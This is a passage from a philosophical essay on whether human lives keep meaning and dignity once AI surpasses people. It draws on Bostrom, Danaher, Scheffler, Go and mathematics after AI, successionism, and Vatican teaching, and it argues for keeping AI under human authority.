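The most complex organisms today are far more complex than anything alive three billion years ago. This seems to support Teilhard, but Stephen Jay Gould gave another explanation in *Full House* (1996). Life began about as simple as it could be, so at first it could only become more complex. If 1,000 lineages start at the minimum and each takes 100 steps, up or down with equal probability, except that none can go below the minimum, they will finish about 8 steps above it on average. The most complex will probably be more than 30 steps above it, but most will still be near the minimum. Similarly, bacteria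 still far outnumber animals and plants, and some lineages have become simpler, such as tapeworms, which have lost their guts.

Even if evolution had a direction, we would have no duty to follow it, just as people in a boat have no duty to go to the sea because the river runs there. In "The Absurd" (1971), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines us discovering that other creatures are raising us for food. We would then have a role in something larger, but it would not give our lives meaning, and losing that role would not take meaning away. As Williams argued, human beings can matter to one another without mattering to the universe.

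Belief in God changes this argument but does not make humanity a bootloader for AI. Simpson thought that science could not reach the first cause of the universe, so someone can accept his biology and still believe that God intended humans to exist. Their purpose would then come from God, and an AI would not acquire it by being cleverer. Teilhard, writing about race, also condemned the idea of one branch of the tree rising over the death of the others. An AI that flourished by displacing humanity would fit that description too.

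Huxley's version also leaves people with something to do. He thought our job was essentially to realise human possibilities as fully as we can, and he counted enjoying our own capacities as part of our cosmic duty. An AI might do more than we can for future generations, but people would still have to develop their own abilities, such as by learning to paint.

Simpson concluded: "Evolution has no purpose; man must supply this for himself." If he was right, AI cannot take away a purpose that evolution never gave us. It might still undermine the purposes people supply for themselves, by achieving them more easily than people can.

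### When machines do everything better

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers whether life would still have meaning if technology had solved every practical problem. People without jobs could still exercise, study and bring up children, but technology might achieve the practical aims of these activities better. If a pill keeps you as fit as running does, you no longer need to run to stay fit. A robot might soothe your baby better than you do. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy, in contrast to the shallow redundancy of losing a job.

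He does not conclude that life would be empty. People could still have great pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as players do when they accept the rules of a game. Some ordinary purposes would survive because they require a particular person. If your grandmother wants you to visit, for example, someone who is better at conversation can't take your place.

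Danaher is more specific about what people would lose. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), he and the philosopher Sven Nyholm argue that an achievement depends on the person's contribution and effort as well as a good result. A doctor who passes on an AI's correct diagnosis has helped the patient but has not achieved much.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher suggests that people could find achievement in games. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. A robot that putts perfectly does not spoil her game, because getting the ball into the hole serves no practical need.

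Games cannot replace work that other people need. A researcher who spends thirty years on a malaria vaccine wants fewer children to die, so she should be glad if an AI produces a better one in an afternoon. But she would also lose a way of being useful to people who needed her. That loss would be real, though it would be wrong to let malaria continue so that researchers could keep working on it.

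### Go players and mathematicians

Machines have played Go better than people since March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the top player, there would be an entity he could not defeat. Most professionals kept playing, and their play improved.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a modern Go program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their moves had changed little for decades but rose after AlphaGo. Players also tried new moves more often, and their new moves were better than before.

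The study measured how well people play, not whether they find playing worthwhile, and it could not follow those who gave up. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million members in December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, which hints that enthusiasm for chess has survived.

Mathematics is a harder test, because mathematicians want to discover new truths, and they can't if a machine discovers them first. In 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, responded with experimental rules for 2027. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission must include a video of an author explaining the work,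 and nobody may submit more than five papers.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theory faculty had proposed something similar for hiring. They want committees to consider any works a candidate produced before July 2026 but at most three from then on, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

Both proposals reward understanding, which a person cannot delegate. The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians aim at human understanding more than at a stock of proved theorems. If he is right, they will still have plenty to do after a machine proves a theorem. But the STOC rules are also a defence against a surge in submissions. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 in earlier years. The rules are therefore better evidence of what institutions want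 to protect than of how researchers feel. Someone who hoped to be the first to prove a great theorem may get little comfort from explaining a machine's proof on video.

We can learn little from either field about losing a livelihood. Go tournaments exclude computers and spectators want to watch people, so professionals could keep earning prize money, but accountants can't rely on clients to prefer work done by a person. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before. They were also very poor, so the study does not show how people would live with a good income and no job. Many pensioners enjoy that life, but they have careers behind them and live in a society that still runs on human work.

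Losing political power is different from being outperformed. A Go player who loses to a computer can still vote, sue and go on strike. If people lost those powers, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, they would have good reason to feel that their efforts made no difference, and a hobby would not change that. This is a reason to keep AI under human authority, which people could do even if AI outclassed them at everything else.

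### Those who come after us

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked how far the value of our lives depends on future people. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after we die. In his doomsday case, you will live to a normal old age, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after you die. Scheffler thinks most of us would be horrified and many activities would seem pointless. Few people would keep looking for a cancer cure that was fifty years away, and he suspects even art and scholarship would lose much of their appeal.

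Scheffler's infertility case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, tests whether the horror is only grief for children and friends who would die early. In this case nobody dies early, but no woman has had a baby for 25 years, so humanity will end when those now alive have lived out their lives. Scheffler thinks people would still lose confidence in the value of what they do. If he is right, that confidence depends on the existence of people not yet born, in some ways more than on our own survival.

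This is a conjecture about psychology, and Scheffler supports it mainly with imagined cases. Two philosophers commenting in the same book are less gloomy. Harry Frankfurt points out that people value many things for their own sake, such as friendship and music. Susan Wolf suggests that people who faced the end together might find meaning in caring for one another.

If humanity's end within a century would make our lives meaningless, it is hard to say why an end in billions of years would not. Yet most people find it funny when the young Alvy Singer, in the film *Annie Hall*, stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart.

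Charles Rubin's *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* (The New Atlantis, 2023) reviews Adam Kirsch's book about people who welcome human extinction. Rubin distinguishes extinction at some unknowable date from extinction that people adopt as a goal or stop resisting. He argues that death can add to the meaning of a person's life partly because each person is a link in a chain of generations, but the last generation would pass nothing on. He cites Kant's point that progress requires us to work for ends we will never enjoy, which is bearable because our descendants will enjoy them. Rubin asks why people should maintain institutions or have children if there will be no descendants.

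Successionists can reply that their future would include descendants. Shiller's gradual replacement is the infertility case with artificial children added, and Danaher thinks such children could carry on something like human life. Rubin treats the rise of superintelligences that we could not comprehend as another form of nothingness, but this is hasty if the machines are conscious and care about what we began. Whether they could be the heirs we need depends on which human project they would be continuing.

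| Project | What it needs from the future | Would conscious AI heirs do? | Would unconscious AI do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cure for dementia | Human patients | No | No |
| A mathematical theory | Minds that understand and extend it | Yes, if it interested them | It might extend the theory, but nobody would appreciate it |
| A novel about growing old | Readers whom it can move | Perhaps, though they might never age | No |
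| The survival of Welsh | Speakers who use it with one another | Only if they wanted to speak it | No |
| A restored rainforest | Somebody or something to protect it | Yes | Yes, for the animals' sake |

People already accept heirs who are not their relatives. A violin maker without children can pass on her craft to a pupil, who counts as her heir because he cares about violins and will keep trying to make better ones. Even if an AI stored every recording of spoken Welsh, it would only be an archive. But a group of conscious AIs that argued and told jokes in Welsh might be heirs to the language, though perhaps not the ones its present speakers would have chosen.

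### Worth without superiority

Some critics of transhumanism and succession hold that human worth never depended on being better than anything else. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on AI, warns that too close a comparison between human and artificial intelligence encourages us to value people for the work they can do. It says a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God, so an unconscious patient has as much dignity as a brilliant scientist. The note also lists things that AI can't do, such as moral discernment, but its argument about worth would be just as strong if a future AI could do them all.

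Leo XIV takes the same view in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). According to *Leo's First Encyclical* (Where Peter Is, 2026), he describes dignity as a gift from God that does not depend on a person's abilities, and warns people against treating themselves as projects to optimise. When Cardinal Fernández presented the encyclical, he rejected the claim that humanity has reached its expiry date and needs an evolutionary leap to a new form of life (*Address by His Eminence Card. Victor Manuel Fernández*, 2026).

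In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), the Catholic Church's International Theological Commission considers the transhumanist search for immortality through technology naive and arrogant. It describes posthumanism, by which it mostly means the critical school, as escapism that starts by devaluing human beings.

Fernández also draws on the encyclical to argue that people often flourish through their limits. Weakness and failure can teach compassion, and abolishing all pain would mean abolishing love, since those who love suffer. He is grateful for modern medicine, so he doesn't defend every limit, but it is hard to say which ones we should keep. Grief may be inseparable from love, but dementia isn't, and curing it would give many couples more years to love each other.

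People who do not believe in God can't accept the Vatican's reason for human dignity, but they may still agree that dignity does not depend on intelligence. Parents do not value their daughter less when they meet a cleverer child. Dignity is different from meaning, though. A woman who finds her life empty has as much dignity as anyone. That gives other people a reason to treat her well, but it may not make her life feel less empty.

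The political scientist Francis Fukuyama looked for a secular basis for equal dignity in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He called it Factor X, the essential human quality that remains when we set aside accidental traits such as skin colour, looks and talent. He identified it with the whole that reason, language and emotion form in a human being, rather than with any one of them. An AI could therefore reason better than we do without having a higher moral status. Fukuyama worried more that enhancement would alter this whole and destroy the basis for treating people as equals. Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that posthumans could have dignity too, and that this need not reduce ours.

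Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, put more weight on how people act. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003), he argued that when people get their results from a drug, what they do is less truly their own. If an activity is valuable because people do it themselves, it keeps that value even when a machine does it better.

Kass is better known for "The Wisdom of Repugnance", a 1997 essay against human cloning. Kirsch objects that people once felt repugnance at homosexuality and racial mixing. Rubin answers that Kass never thought all repugnance was wise, but treated it as a prompt for reflection. This defence is fair, but it means disgust at a posthuman future proves little until someone finds a good reason for it.

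### Feeling as a qualification to lead

Stewart's claim that ethics has to rest on feeling is a different kind of defence, because it gives humans an advantage over AI as leaders. On this view, an AI might imitate sympathy perfectly, as some psychopaths do, but nothing would keep it kind, and it could change its ethics within a single processing cycle. Stewart also holds that erasing a conscious AI would not be immoral, however desperately it pleaded, because it could not feel what death means.

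All of this depends on machines being unable to feel, which Stewart also defends by pointing to the complexity of living things. One end of a single synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, contains about 1,000 different proteins, and Stewart quotes an estimate that a full analysis of their possible interactions would take about 2,000 years. Stewart infers that the only way to make a being with our feelings is to grow one. This complexity is a good reason to doubt that engineers will copy a human body molecule by molecule, but it does not show that feeling requires such a copy. Octopuses behave as though they feel pain, even though most of their neurons are in their arms and their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago.

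Stewart also borrows the argument that a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as a flight simulator does not fly. But a simulated calculator does calculate. The comparison works only if consciousness is more like flying than like calculating, and the two sides disagree about that.

The link between feeling and ethics is also weaker than Stewart's argument requires. He cites research connecting lower sensitivity to pain with callousness, but people born unable to feel physical pain can still be kind, and having a central nervous system has not stopped tyrants from being cruel. If a machine felt more deeply than we do, Stewart's reasoning would give it the better claim to lead, whereas human dignity would be unchanged under the Vatican's argument.
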